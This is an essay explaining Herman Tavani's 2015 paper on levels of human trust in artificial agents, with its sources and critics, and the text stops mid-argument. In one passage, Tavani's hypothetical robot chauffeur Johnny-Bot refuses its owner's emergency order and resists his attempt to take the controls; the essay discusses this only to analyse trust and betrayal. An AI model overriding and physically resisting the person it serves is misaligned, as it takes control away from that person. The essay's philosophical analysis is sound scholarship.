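# Herman Tavani's "Levels of Trust in the Context of Machine Ethics" (2015)

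## The question of trusting machines and the Buechner–Tavani model

Herman Tavani's *Levels of Trust in the Context of Machine Ethics* (2015) is a philosophical paper about whether humans can have relationships of trust with artificial agents, meaning software or robots that can act to some degree without direct human control. Tavani, an American philosopher who writes on the ethics of computing, published it in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. The paper belongs to machine ethics, the study of whether and how people can make machines act ethically. Tavani argues that humans can have such relationships, and that the trust in them comes in four levels, which he matches loosely to the four kinds of ethical agent that the philosopher James Moor distinguished in 2006.

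Tavani's short answer to whether people can trust machines rests on a model of trust that he and Jeff Buechner, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had worked out in their 2011 paper "Trust and Multi-Agent Systems". People say they trust autopilots, cash dispensers and the family car. The dispute is over whether "trust" here means anything more than that people depend on these machines and usually get what they want from them.

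### Reliance and trust

A man might leave for work each morning when he sees a neighbour pass his window with her dog. If she sleeps in one day and he misses his train, he may curse his luck, but he has no complaint against her because she never owed him a signal. If she had promised to knock on his door at eight and then slept in, he could reasonably feel that she had let him down.

In the first case the man relies on his neighbour, and in the second he trusts her. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, a Stanford honours thesis in philosophy, traces the distinction to a 1986 article by Annette Baier, who separated trust from "mere reliance" by the possibility of betrayal. We are disappointed when something we merely rely on fails, but we are liable to feel betrayed when someone we trust fails us.

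Buechner and Tavani drew on three philosophers to explain why the two feel so different. One was P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" described two attitudes we can take towards another person. We take the objective attitude when we treat the person as something to predict and manage. We take the participant attitude when we are ready to hold the person responsible, which opens us to what Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude.

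Richard Holton applied this to trust in 1994. On his view, to trust someone is to rely on them while taking a "participant stance" towards them, which means being prepared to resent it if they let us down and to be grateful if they come through. His favourite illustration is the trust fall from drama class. A student can decide to fall backwards without quite believing that the others will catch her, so trust can't simply be a confident prediction. Buechner and Tavani wanted to apply this account to machines, but Holton himself used a machine as his contrast case. He thought we feel only disappointment when a machine lets us down.

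The third philosopher is Margaret Urban Walker, who writes in *Moral Repair* (2006) that trust "links reliance with responsibility". In her view, we trust people when we rely on them to behave in a certain way and expect them to do so with the awareness that others may hold them responsible if they don't. Walker adds that both the expectation and the awareness may be implicit; a passer-by who keeps a decent distance on the pavement, for example, needn't be thinking about trust.

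The Buechner–Tavani model depends on the notion of a normative expectation. In *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, Buechner (2013) uses a phrase of Walker's to separate two senses of "expect". If I expect *that* you will do something, I am predicting it, whereas if I expect it *of* you, I am demanding it and am entitled to resentment if you fail without a good excuse. Buechner insists that neither implies the other. A teacher may predict that a pupil's essay will be late again and still expect punctuality of him, and a homeowner may predict that burglars will try the back door without expecting it of them.

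### The five conditions

On the model, a person A trusts an agent B to do something when five conditions hold. In paraphrase:

1. A has a normative expectation that B will do it, perhaps resting on some reason or motive.
2. B is responsible for doing it.
3. A is disposed to expect, again normatively, that B will go about it responsibly.
4. A's normative expectation may turn out to be mistaken.
5. Once all of this is in place, A develops a disposition to trust B.

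Suppose Ana is going away for a week and asks her neighbour Ben to feed her cat, and he agrees. Ana doesn't just predict that Ben will feed the cat; she expects it of him because he said he would. Ben is responsible for the feeding, so if the cat goes hungry, he owes Ana an explanation. She also expects him to act responsibly in ways neither of them spelled out. If the shop has run out of the usual food, he should buy another kind, and if the cat stops eating, he should ring the vet. Buechner emphasizes this feature of trust. No one could list in advance everything that might go wrong, and he argues that trust means we don't have to try, because we trust the other person to deal with problems as they arise, within the limits of what a human being can do.

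Ana may be wrong about Ben, who might forget. She would still have trusted him, so the model allows for mistaken trust. Her trust is also a settled disposition, and she doesn't go over her reasons for it every evening in the hotel.

The conditions also exclude some cases that look like trust from outside. If Ana thought of Ben as a creature of habit who tips food into any bowl he sees, she would only be relying on him, even though he had taken on a duty, because trust requires A to see B as responsible. Ana can still trust Ben if someone forced her to count on him, as long as the force didn't produce her normative expectation.

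The list is flawed as a definition because its fifth condition uses the word "trust". A charitable reading is that the other four conditions define trust and the disposition in the fifth makes it last. This fits Buechner's later paper, *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (2020), which explains that without such a disposition people would have to keep establishing that the conditions for trust still held.

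If an automatic feeder replaces Ben, Ana can still predict that it will fill the bowl at seven, and she can be wrong. The feeder may be responsible for filling the bowl in the sense in which a blocked gutter is responsible for a damp wall, but the model needs more than that. Ben can explain himself, apologise, or offer an excuse that Ana accepts or rejects, and the feeder can do none of these things. This makes the other conditions hard to meet too. Ana can hardly expect the feeder to act responsibly if it can't be responsible at all. Nor can she easily expect the feeding of it, since that expectation brings with it a readiness to resent, and resentment towards a machine is misplaced, even though people do feel it. Buechner raises the same worry with an example from baking. We expect dough to rise in the oven, but it would be incoherent to resent the dough if it didn't.

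A cleverer feeder would provide only part of what Ana wanted from Ben. If it weighed the cat, ordered food before supplies ran out and messaged the vet when the cat lost its appetite, it could cope with contingencies, but it still wouldn't be accountable to her.

According to Kearns, Buechner and Tavani held that the notions of normative expectation and responsibility make the model hard to extend to artificial agents. In the notes to their 2011 paper, they take no position on whether such agents are moral agents, but they agree with Moor that machines can have an ethical impact at several levels even if we can't hold them morally accountable. They therefore needed an account of trust in machines that didn't first require proving that machines can be responsible for what they do.

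### Default trust: the subway, the airline and the online payment

They found it in another part of Walker's book. Much of our trust is in strangers. Walker's example is a subway platform, where a waiting passenger trusts the others to leave her enough room that she doesn't end up on the track, and they trust her to do the same. Each knows how people normally behave there and knows that the others know it too.

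Walker calls this default trust, and the subway system a zone of default trust, meaning a familiar setting in which people trust one another to behave normally without thinking about it. The expectation is still normative: a passenger who is shoved in the back thinks the shove was wrong, not just unexpected. But she had no particular person in mind beforehand. The passengers are "generic" individuals to one another, in Buechner and Tavani's phrase.

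Buechner and Tavani went further than Walker, whose zones contain only human trustees. According to Kearns, they let the generic individual represent a real person, a group, or something nonhuman, such as a computer network. If the passenger's trust never depended on exactly who was standing behind her, perhaps it doesn't have to depend on whether a human was there.

People can also place default trust in an organisation or system as a whole, which is called diffuse default trust. For example, a traveller might buy a ticket, get through security and learn at the gate that the airline has sold her seat twice. She doesn't know who wrote the booking software or who approved the overselling, and she may think the clerk at the gate is doing his best, so she resents the airline. Walker says that in such cases we rely on a "mode of organization" that is supposed to enable whoever fills each role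 to do the job, rather than on individual employees for particular tasks.

People say that they trust an airline and mean it, so Buechner and Tavani hold that a theory of trust should explain that statement without reducing it to trust in each member of staff. They argue that if an organisation can be trusted in this way, so can a network of artificial agents.

Their standard case is a financial transaction over the internet. A customer pays for a pair of shoes. One program checks her card, another screens the payment for fraud, a third passes the money between banks, and people maintain all three. If the money leaves her account and no order arrives, she feels wronged, though she usually won't know whether a person or a program made the mistake. She expected the payment to go through properly, without distinguishing between the human and artificial agents responsible for it. In *A Revision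 of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, Buechner uses this case to answer the point about dough. Inside a zone of default trust, a person can normatively expect things of generic human beings and also of artificial agents, because trust "diffuses" to the latter. Rising dough has no comparable place among agents of whom we already expect things.

This argument is ingenious, but its weak point is the word "diffuses". The customer plausibly doesn't distinguish between people and programs, but it doesn't follow that she trusts each program. A traveller can trust the subway, which includes escalators as well as passengers, without trusting the escalators in any sense richer than reliance. The argument needs a principle for deciding which parts of a trusted system are themselves trusted. Buechner refers to the earlier papers for how default trust extends to artificial agents, and in 2020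 he leaves to a further paper the detailed account of how it extends to those that lack a self in any substantial sense. It is also easier to make sense of trusting the airline than of trusting the software, because the airline has people who can apologise, pay compensation and change the booking policy in response to a customer's resentment. The customer's trust in the payment system may well make sense as trust because of the bank behind it.

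The philosopher Lloyd Carr, who is mostly sympathetic to Buechner and Tavani, doubts in *Trust* that zones of default trust are at all common, even among humans. People who live with crime, prejudice or ethnic hostility have to stay wary, so distrust may be their more natural default. That seems right, though it limits the model's reach more than it refutes the model. It suggests that a customer whose bank's software has wrongly frozen her account three times this year isn't in a zone of default trust when she pays for her shoes.

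Carr also finds something close to a contradiction in the idea. A default attitude arises without thought, whereas a normative expectation is a judgment about what someone ought to do, and it is unclear how anyone could make such a judgment without thinking. Walker's definition contains the beginnings of a reply, since it allows expectations to be implicit. The passenger on the platform never formulated a rule about shoving, yet she immediately feels indignation rather than surprise. That is hard to explain unless she expected something of the people around her all along.

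### Software agents that can break a commitment

In the last part of their 2011 paper, Buechner and Tavani discuss an experiment with no human participants. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues built a simulation, SPIRE, to study what happens when a software agent commits to a team task and then gets a better offer, and they described it in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (2002).

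In most of the runs the team had 60 agents and worked for 52 simulated weeks of 40 time slots each. Each slot contained 50 tasks, or 2,000 a week, and each task was worth between 5 and 100 units of income. Every week the program also made outside offers, equal in number to 30 per cent of the tasks. These were worth between 100 and 195 units, so even the lowest offer paid as much as the best task. To accept one, an agent had to default on a task it had already taken on. If a teammate was free, it did the task instead; otherwise the task went undone. The whole team shared the cost equally in both cases, but the cost was higher when no teammate was free.

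Grosz and colleagues compared two social norms for discouraging defaults. Under a ranking policy, each default lowered an agent's score by 1 point if a teammate took over and by 5 if none could. The effect of old defaults halved every week, and agents with better scores got more valuable tasks. Under a discount policy, agents received tasks at random, but those with poor records got less than full pay for some of them.

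The agents could also have something like a conscience. Each kept a private tally of "brownie points", which rose when it turned down an outside offer and fell when it defaulted. In deciding what to do, an agent scored each option by the formula

U = (1 − w) × income + w × brownie points,

with both quantities scaled so that they could be added. Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to its own good standing. Income meant present income plus an estimate of future income, and a second parameter, δ, fixed how much the future counted: the agent multiplied its estimate for next week by δ/(1 − δ). It defaulted whenever defaulting got the higher score.

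When all the agents were alike, those under the ranking policy earned most with δ at 0.4 and w at 0.1. With lower settings they defaulted too often and the shared costs used up the gains, and with higher ones they turned down too many good offers. Under the discount policy the best settings were 0.85 for δ and zero for w. A modest conscience therefore helped under the ranking policy but not under the discount policy, at least in this environment. The multiplier on next week's income was about 0.67 under the ranking policy and 5.7 under the discount policy, so agents under the discount policy did best when they cared much more about the future.

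The researchers then mixed more and less responsible agents in one team. They had predicted that the responsible agents would do better, but under both norms the less responsible ones earned slightly more, because they kept the whole of each outside offer while everyone shared the damage. Yet a team of only less responsible agents did worse than a team of responsible ones, much as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Because the less responsible agents' advantage was so small, Grosz and colleagues concluded that designers would have little reason to build agents less responsible than the standard.

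Buechner and Tavani argued from this that ethicists who want to understand trust between people can learn from experiments on artificial agents. They valued SPIRE because it lets a researcher change one or two parameters at a time, which no one can do with a marriage or a business partnership. The researcher can then separate the effect of a factor in the agent, such as its concern for its reputation, from that of a factor in its surroundings, such as the number of outside offers. They also considered the simulation's abstractness a strength, because it isolates the logical structure of commitment and trust.

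The SPIRE simulation certainly models commitment, but it is less clear that it models trust. Grosz and colleagues measured income and how often agents defaulted. An agent that defaults loses rank or pay, but no other agent resents it, and the penalties would work just as well on agents that only predicted one another's behavior. An ethicist can learn something from the simulation about when keeping one's word is advantageous. But it doesn't show whether a machine can be responsible to a person, so Tavani's 2015 claim that people can trust machines has to rest on the argument from default trust.

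## How the paper separates four levels of trust

If default trust extends to artificial agents, it covers very different ones, from a bank program that only checks card numbers to a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed. Tavani therefore treats "yes" as only the short answer to whether people can trust machines. His fuller answer distinguishes levels of trust, using James Moor's classification of ethical agents as a framework.

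### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, sorted agents by the sense in which we can call them ethical. The weakest sense covers ethical-impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor gives the examples of a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockey, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders in Qatar.

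Because only consequences count here, a machine can go from good to bad without anyone altering it. Moor imagines a program that stores years as two digits, so it compares dates correctly until the end of 1999 and then treats later dates as earlier ones. He classes it as an ethical-impact agent before 2000 and an unethical-impact agent afterwards.

The designers of implicit ethical agents have foreseen some harm and built in a protection against it. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, so it checks the customer's funds and often limits daily withdrawals. Autopilots are also implicit ethical agents, as are devices that warn pilots when the ground or another aircraft is too close. Moor calls these protections "designed reflexes". The harm needn't be dramatic. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson observe that even a cash machine raises ethical questions, which designers don't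 always notice. Machines can also have built-in vices, such as Moor's example of a computer that a virus has set up to send spam.

Reflexes are little help when a situation is new or when two principles conflict. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even in these harder cases. In Moor's phrase, such agents act from ethics and not merely according to it. He illustrates the idea with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting: don't harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. Moor doesn't think the laws are adequate. A robot that had to prevent all harm might interfere with most of its owner's plans, because most plans carry some risk. But he thinks the stories show what explicit ethical agency would look like, and he suggests testing for it by asking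 a robot to justify its decisions. A cash machine would fail this test because it refuses an overdraft without understanding why overdrafts might be bad for people.

Like explicit agents, full ethical agents make ethical judgments, but they also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's main example is the normal adult human. A machine could in principle reason about ethics as well as a person does and still not be a full ethical agent. Moor leaves open whether any machine could become one, and recommends that machine ethics aim for explicit agents.

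This distinction matters for trust because the Buechner–Tavani model requires a trustee who is responsible in a stronger sense than the causal one. Moor says that we could hold robots that lack full agency *causally* responsible for what they do, and then repair them. On his scheme, none of the machines that clearly exist is the kind of agent that most easily satisfies the model.

### From kinds of agent to levels of trust

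Tavani argues that Moor's classification can help develop a framework of four levels of trust that loosely correspond to Moor's categories, and he illustrates the levels with hypothetical scenarios. The levels reflect how autonomous the artificial agent is, how much risk or vulnerability the human takes on, and whether the two interact directly or indirectly.

The levels of trust correspond only loosely to the kinds of machine because only one of Tavani's three variables, autonomy, is a feature of the machine. The other two are risk, which falls on the human, and directness, which is a feature of the relationship between human and machine. The level of trust can therefore also depend on who trusts the machine and what they trust it to do. For example, a captain who switches on an autopilot and a passenger on the same flight depend on the same implicit ethical agent, but only the captain interacts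 with it directly, so their levels of trust can differ.

Moor's own categories are also too loose to support a strict hierarchy. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) says that a single agent can be of more than one kind, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be "only a matter of degree". A cash machine, for instance, has both ethical consequences and built-in safeguards. The four kinds also concern different things, in turn an agent's effects, design, reasoning and inner nature, rather than increasing amounts of one thing. The top kind poses a further difficulty for a theory of trust in machines, since the only uncontroversial full ethical agents are human beings.

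Carr, a colleague whose work Tavani advised on, described the theory slightly differently in January 2014. He said that Tavani, Buechner and Judith Simon argued for different "strengths" or "levels" of diffuse default trust, which depend on factors including the machine's sophistication on Moor's scale, autonomy, risk and directness. Moor's classification is one factor among several in this account, whereas in Tavani's abstract it is the model for the levels themselves. If a machine's kind is only one factor, a simple machine in a dangerous setting might call for a higher level of trust than a sophisticated one that recommends films. If the kinds are the model for the levels, that result would need some explaining.

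### Autonomy, risk and directness

Carr takes three features of an autonomous agent from Tavani and Buechner's companion paper on autonomy. The agent acts without direct human control. Its actions are meaningful, in that they serve some end or suit its surroundings. Humans typically control it through some form of education, such as training or persuasion.

A boulder rolling downhill is under nobody's control, but its path serves no purpose. A remote-controlled drone does useful things, but only as its operator steers it. A guide dog has all three features: it leads its owner around a hole that nobody told it about, and does so because someone trained it. The cash machine is harder to place. It approves and refuses withdrawals without supervision, but the bank changes its behaviour by rewriting its program. The machine isn't autonomous at all if control through education is strictly necessary,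 but it has a little autonomy if "typically" allows exceptions.

Carr explains why we can trust a machine only if it has at least a little autonomy. If I controlled a machine completely, I would only have to trust myself to make it do what I wanted, and if someone else controlled it completely, I would be trusting that person. His example is pilots who hand over a landing in fog to the autopilot. They should trust it to land the plane only if it can abandon the landing when conditions require it. Carr distinguishes an autopilot that lacks this ability from one that can't abandon a risky landing because its software has crashed, which is a breakdown rather than a lack of autonomy.

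Carr's minimum requirement for trust creates a problem for the lowest level. A digital watch has no alternative to showing the time, so on his view no one can trust it, even though Moor counts it as an ethical-impact agent. Either the lowest level applies only to ethical-impact agents with some autonomy, or it is trust in a weaker sense than Carr's.

An agent with more autonomy can do what the person trusting it intended when following the request literally wouldn't work, but it also has more ways to let that person down. Carr concludes that as autonomy and risk increase, a rational person needs stronger evidence that the agent is trustworthy, especially when a great deal is at stake.

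Carr separates two things that Tavani's phrase "risk/vulnerability" seems to combine. He uses "risk" for the chance that the trustee won't do what we trust it to do, whether because of the trustee or something like the weather, and "stakes" for the value of that thing to the person who trusts. These can vary independently. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £20 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £200,000 both have an expected loss of 20p, but only the larger loss is likely to ruin anyone. The word "vulnerability" suggests that the size of the possible loss should count as well as its probability.

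Carr attributes to Niklas Luhmann and Diego Gambetta, among others, the view that we trust only when we stand to lose more than we stand to gain. Suppose a robot can operate on a patient's eyes to moderately improve her vision, but failure would leave her permanently blind. On this view, she trusts the robot if she goes ahead even though avoiding blindness matters more to her than the improvement. If the improvement matters more, she has merely calculated that the robot is worth relying on. Carr rejects this view for trust between people but thinks it may have merit for trust in machines. If it is right, then below a certain level of risk we only rely on machines, rather than trusting them at a low level.

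Directness is the least obvious of the three variables. A customer directly operates a cash machine, but an online shopper never encounters the program that screens her payment for fraud. De Laat, in *Trusting the (ro)botic other* (2016), describes how people can come to trust robots through an institution. Patients who trust a hospital, for example, will also trust it to have tested its robots before using them, so strictly speaking they are relying on the hospital's accountability.

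The argument from default trust needed a rule for when trust reaches agents we never meet, and Carr offers one. His example is Sally, an astronaut on the International Space Station. She trusts the people and machines she deals with to keep her supplied with water, and they depend on other people and machines, some of them on Earth. Carr proposes that her trust extends along these chains to every agent on which the water supply depends. It doesn't extend to her electric toothbrush, because the toothbrush plays no part in supplying water.

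The same rule would extend a shopper's trust in her bank to the fraud-screening program if the bank couldn't make the payment without it. It would leave out the escalators in a subway, because Carr restricts trust to agents and an escalator isn't one in his sense. But I may depend on many programs in this way without knowing that they exist, and it's hard to say that I normatively expect anything of them. Carr says that the extended trust differs in kind from the trust it starts from, which makes it doubtful that directness simply increases or decreases trust.

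### Four machines and eight profiles

Giving each variable just two values makes it easier to see how they might combine. Neither the examples in the table nor their placements come from Tavani.

| Who trusts what | Moor's kind | Autonomy | Risk | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer trusts a cash machine to pay out £50 | Implicit | Low | Low | Direct |
| A passenger trusts an autopilot to land in fog | Implicit | Low | High | Indirect |
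| A frail man trusts a care robot to lift him out of bed | Implicit | High | High | Direct |
| A user trusts an AI agent to pay bills from her accounts | Implicit or explicit | High | High | Direct |

The care robot counts as highly autonomous here because it learned in training to adjust its grip and pace. Its mistakes could break the man's hip. The AI agent decides which bills to pay and when, and it could lose the user's savings. Its place in Moor's classification depends on how it handles difficult cases. If it only refuses payments to accounts on a fixed blacklist, it is an implicit ethical agent. If it notices that a payment looks like a scam, and weighs the user's right to spend her own money against the harm to her, it is at least on the way to being an explicit one.

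Moor puts the cash machine and the autopilot in the same category, but they differ in risk and directness. The care robot and the AI agent have the same profile, though they may be of different kinds. The same autopilot also has a different profile for the captain than for the passenger.

Three variables with two values each give eight profiles, but Tavani has only four levels, so some rule must group the profiles. One simple rule gives a point each for high autonomy, high risk and direct interaction. The totals run from 0 to 3, which makes four levels. The care robot and the AI agent score 3 and the captain's autopilot scores 2. But the passenger's autopilot ties with the cash machine at 1, even though the passenger is risking their life and the cash machine's user is risking £50.

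It isn't clear that direct interaction should earn the point, since depending on a machine you can't see arguably takes more trust. If indirect interaction gets the point instead, the cash machine drops to 0 and the captain's autopilot to 1, while the passenger's autopilot rises to 2, the same as the care robot and the AI agent. The passenger's trust then ranks above the captain's instead of below it.

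Another rule would assign one level to each of the four combinations of autonomy and risk. But this leaves out directness, one of Tavani's variables, and someone would still have to decide whether a machine with low autonomy and high risk ranks above one with high autonomy and low risk. There are 40,824 ways to sort eight profiles into four ranked levels without leaving a level empty, and although most are unreasonable, many are not.

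We can't tell which of these rules applies from Tavani's statement that the levels "reflect" the three variables, or from Carr's list of factors. We know which variables to compare, but without weights, thresholds or an order of priority, we can rank two systems only when the variables don't conflict. The AI agent ranks above the cash machine, for example, because it has more autonomy and poses more risk, and both interactions are direct.

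### What a level measures

It is unclear what the levels are levels *of*, which makes it harder to choose a rule. They could measure how much trust a person gives a machine or how much the evidence warrants, or they could mark different kinds of trust. The wider literature does little to clarify this. Carr notes that Russell Hardin speaks of levels of trust according to whom or what we trust, from an individual up to society, while Gambetta uses "levels" alongside "degrees" and "intensities".

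The levels can't easily be amounts of warranted trust. Carr holds that a degree of trust is rational only if it matches the strength of a person's evidence that the trustee is trustworthy, and none of Tavani's three variables measures evidence. Two care robots of the same design would have the same autonomy, could cause the same injuries, and would interact with people just as directly. But if one has lifted people safely for five years and the other dropped two residents last month, anyone who knows their records has good reason to trust the first far more.

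The sources' wording favours reading the levels as amounts of trust that people give. Carr speaks of "strengths" of trust and cites Tavani's paper, then still forthcoming, as "Degrees of Trust in the Context of Machine Ethics". But the three variables don't fit this reading very well either. Two passengers on the same flight have the same profile, even if one is asleep and the other is gripping the armrest. Carr also finds the idea of a degree of trust somewhat odd. If you tell a friend that you half trust her to do something, she may fairly complain that you don't trust her to do it.

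The variables fit best with the view that the levels differ in kind. They describe what the machine can do on its own, what the person stands to lose and whether the two deal with each other directly. These are facts about the relationship, not about the strength of anyone's feelings. Moor's four categories are also kinds, and in Carr's terminology, differences in how we trust different sorts of agent are differences of kind. Tavani's levels are most plausibly kinds of trust relationship, ranked by how much each requires of the person who trusts. On this reading, the nervous passenger and the sleeping one are at the same level, and trust at a high level can still be misplaced. The man who lets the care robot lift him may be trusting at the highest level, but he is making a mistake if that robot dropped two residents last month.

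## Objections to the argument, and the replies

Some of Tavani's critics deny that a machine is the sort of thing anyone can trust. Others, including Carr, think that people can trust machines but doubt that default trust explains how. Neither group denies that people depend on machines and often call this trust.

### Reliance without trust

Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that we can rely on AI but can't trust it. For Ryan, when we trust someone to do something, we are confident that they will do it, believe they are competent and make ourselves vulnerable to them. AI can meet these conditions. Passengers may be confident that a self-driving car will get them home, the car may drive well, and they will be hurt if it doesn't. But trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief about why the other party will do what we trust them to do, and Ryan thinks AI doesn't meet these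 two conditions.

Philosophers disagree about which motive trust requires. Some say that the person we trust must act out of goodwill and be moved by our counting on them. Others say that the person must have a commitment we can hold them responsible for. Ryan argues that AI meets neither condition, because it cares about nobody and can't bear responsibility. AI would qualify if trust were only a prediction from past performance, but Ryan calls that reliance. His example, from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently because he fears legal action. They can count on his behaviour, but they would be unwise to call that trust.

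Ryan also uses one of Tavani's scenarios against him. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to run a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down and concludes that he may have trusted Johnny more than he should have. But he thinks it would be unfair to say Johnny betrayed him, because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

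This concession weakens Tavani's argument. We excuse a human chauffeur who is late because an accident has closed the road, but we still regard him as answerable for his driving. We don't regard a toddler who releases the handbrake as answerable at all. Johnny is more like the toddler, because everything it does results from its programming, which would excuse any failure. If Tavani could never fairly feel betrayed by Johnny, it is hard to see how he expected anything *of* it, in Walker's sense, rather than just expecting *that* it would obey.

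Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, excludes machines for a different reason. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party doesn't micromanage the other and leaves it free to defect. Robots don't qualify because they aren't peers. They could still be free to defect, since even the simulated agents in SPIRE could break their commitments. Bryson groups most humans with many corporations, as parties that are unique, vulnerable and able to know the law and carry it out. She groups intelligent legal software with shell companies, which can also apply the law but aren't both unique and vulnerable, so threatening either with punishment would presumably achieve little.

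If "peers" means equals, Bryson's definition is too narrow, because children trust their parents and patients trust their surgeons. The definition is more plausible if "peers" means people we can call to account. But then her objection is close to a condition Buechner and Tavani had already accepted, that the trustee is responsible for what we expect of it.

### Defending the claim or changing its meaning

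Buechner replies to the comparison with rising dough that machines belong to zones of default trust and dough doesn't. This reply defends Tavani's claim in its original sense, because it keeps the kind of expectation that separates trust from reliance. But it explains only why people have that expectation, not how a machine could be responsible for meeting it. Villagers who by custom curse the river when it floods may expect better of the river, but their custom doesn't make the river responsible for flooding.

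The dispute is partly about the word "can". *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) separates the questions of whether we can trust social robots, whether they can be trustworthy, and whether we should trust them. Ryan calls trust in AI "misplaced trust", but misplaced trust is still trust, as when someone trusts a con man. If Tavani means only that people can trust machines in this sense, Ryan has little reason to disagree.

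The stronger claim is that machines are "trust-apt", which is Viehoff's (2023) term in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* for things we can correctly assess in terms of trust. Con men are trust-apt, even though they don't deserve trust. Tavani needs this claim because, in his model, the trustee is responsible, not just thought to be.

Mark Coeckelbergh offers a reply that supports only the weaker claim. He thinks that people start out in social relationships that already involve trust, before anyone has weighed the risks, whereas many theories of trust start with separate individuals who consider whether to trust one another. A robot can enter these relationships if it seems enough like another participant, and he calls the result "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust". This fits default trust well, since nobody on a subway platform decides to trust the other passengers. But it changes the meaning of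 "trust", because trust now depends on how the robot appears, while in Tavani's model it depended on responsibility. Sweeney (2023), who examines Coeckelbergh's proposal, holds that trust in social robots must rest on an independent judgement of the product's reliability. That seems right, since a patient can't judge how securely a care robot grips from its friendly voice.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, openly propose a separate notion of trust for today's AI, which they assume has no motives, will or moral obligations. As with trust in people, we trust only what is reliable, we also want something ethical beyond reliability, and this gives us some assurance when we are vulnerable. If Jessie holds a rickety ladder for me, part of my assurance comes from her moral obligation not to let me fall. With an AI system, the assurance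 comes from things like fairness, transparency and human oversight. Because this notion never attributes goodwill to software, it avoids the objection of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" on the grounds that only humans can be trustworthy.

The proposal is coherent, though some of the arguments for it are weak. Zanotti and colleagues argue that we want more than reliability, because some programs for detecting skin cancer perform much worse on dark skin. But a patient with dark skin could say that such a program is unreliable for her. They also argue that "reliance" can hardly capture risk and vulnerability, yet a climber who relies on a rope is vulnerable to its failure. Their proposal doesn't defend Tavani's claim, because it gives up the idea that the machine itself is responsible. They also refuse to extend their notion to lifts and thermostats,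 so it would probably exclude the simplest machines on Tavani's lower levels.

Viehoff thinks that we partly choose what "trust" means, and should ask which concept would serve us best. He points out that if we reserve trust for agents like ourselves, we also lose the ability to *distrust* machines. He lists Tavani's paper among accounts that don't require a trustee to have advanced capacities for agency, and Walker and Holton among those that do. Tavani therefore takes his model from accounts that require these capacities but draws the conclusion of accounts that don't, which helps to explain why his argument is hard to defend as it stands.

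The best reply to Ryan may be a compromise that Tavani doesn't himself offer. Carr describes normative expectations that aren't moral ones. The owner of a guide dog expects that it should do its job fully and well, and if it fails, she can ask for more training without blaming the dog. Viehoff reports a similar view from Philip Nickel, on which doctors can normatively expect a diagnostic AI system to serve its purpose but blame its designer if it doesn't. Tavani could likewise expect Johnny-Bot to cope with emergencies and blame the manufacturer when it doesn't. Such expectations are more than predictions, but they don't entitle us to resent the thing that fails to meet them. We can also demand repairs to a toaster that doesn't toast, so the expectation alone no longer distinguishes trust from reliance.

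### Carr's objections to default trust

Carr has three objections to default trust itself, whether or not the trustee is a machine. The first is that many people live where distrust is the sensible default, which he accepts is an empirical claim. A defender of Tavani could reply with Carr's own example of a driver, who trusts every oncoming stranger not to swerve into her lane, though any of them could kill her. People in dangerous cities extend the same trust when they drive. Most people probably trust without thinking in some parts of life and stay wary in others, and a theory of zones can accommodate that.

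Carr also argues that Buechner and Tavani can't both call trust a default and justify it. He imagines a light with a motion sensor. If "off" is the default, we need a reason for the light to be on but not for it to be off. But Buechner and Tavani explain default trust as an appropriate response to safe and familiar surroundings. Carr thinks this makes default trust a response like any other, as if the light switched itself off when it detected stillness.

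Tavani could reply that a judge needs no evidence to presume a defendant innocent, even though there are good reasons for having that presumption. Carr concedes something similar about his light, where "off" is the default because we want "on" to indicate movement. Similarly, a passenger may need no reason to trust the man behind her, even though a philosopher can explain why it makes sense for passengers to start from trust.

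That explanation is harder to give for machines. We can reasonably presume well of fellow passengers partly because they know the rules and know that everyone else does. A ticket barrier has no such knowledge, so our grounds for presuming that it will work have to be something like its maintenance record, which is a reason to rely on it.

Carr's third objection is that an unthinking disposition can't be a normative expectation. He calls the combination an "involuntary, thoughtless, non-normative, normative expectation". This is contradictory only because Carr added "non-normative". A disposition can be automatic and still involve a standard. For example, a native speaker of English winces at "she go to school" without deciding to apply a rule. The objection also depends on Carr's own definition of trust, which always includes a decision, though he notes that Baier thought it rarely did.

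Carr's comparison with a heartbeat is harder to answer. He suspects that default trust amounts to little more than the way we take our hearts for granted until something goes wrong. He seems to be wrong about our trust in other passengers, because we are indignant when someone shoves us but not when we have a palpitation. But he may be right about machines. When a ticket barrier jams, people are annoyed, and if they are indignant, it is usually with the company.

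Tavani could give up normative expectations and say that trust is reliance we have stopped questioning. Viehoff attributes a view of this kind to C. Thi Nguyen, who thinks we can trust ropes and the ground beneath our feet. Machines would then easily count as things we can trust, but so would our hearts, since we rely on them to keep beating without questioning whether they will.

### From the zone to the machine

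Even if default trust survives these objections, someone who trusts a zone may not trust each machine in it. Carr describes two fallacious ways of inferring trust in each machine from trust in the zone, and warns readers not to interpret Buechner and Tavani's argument as relying on either.

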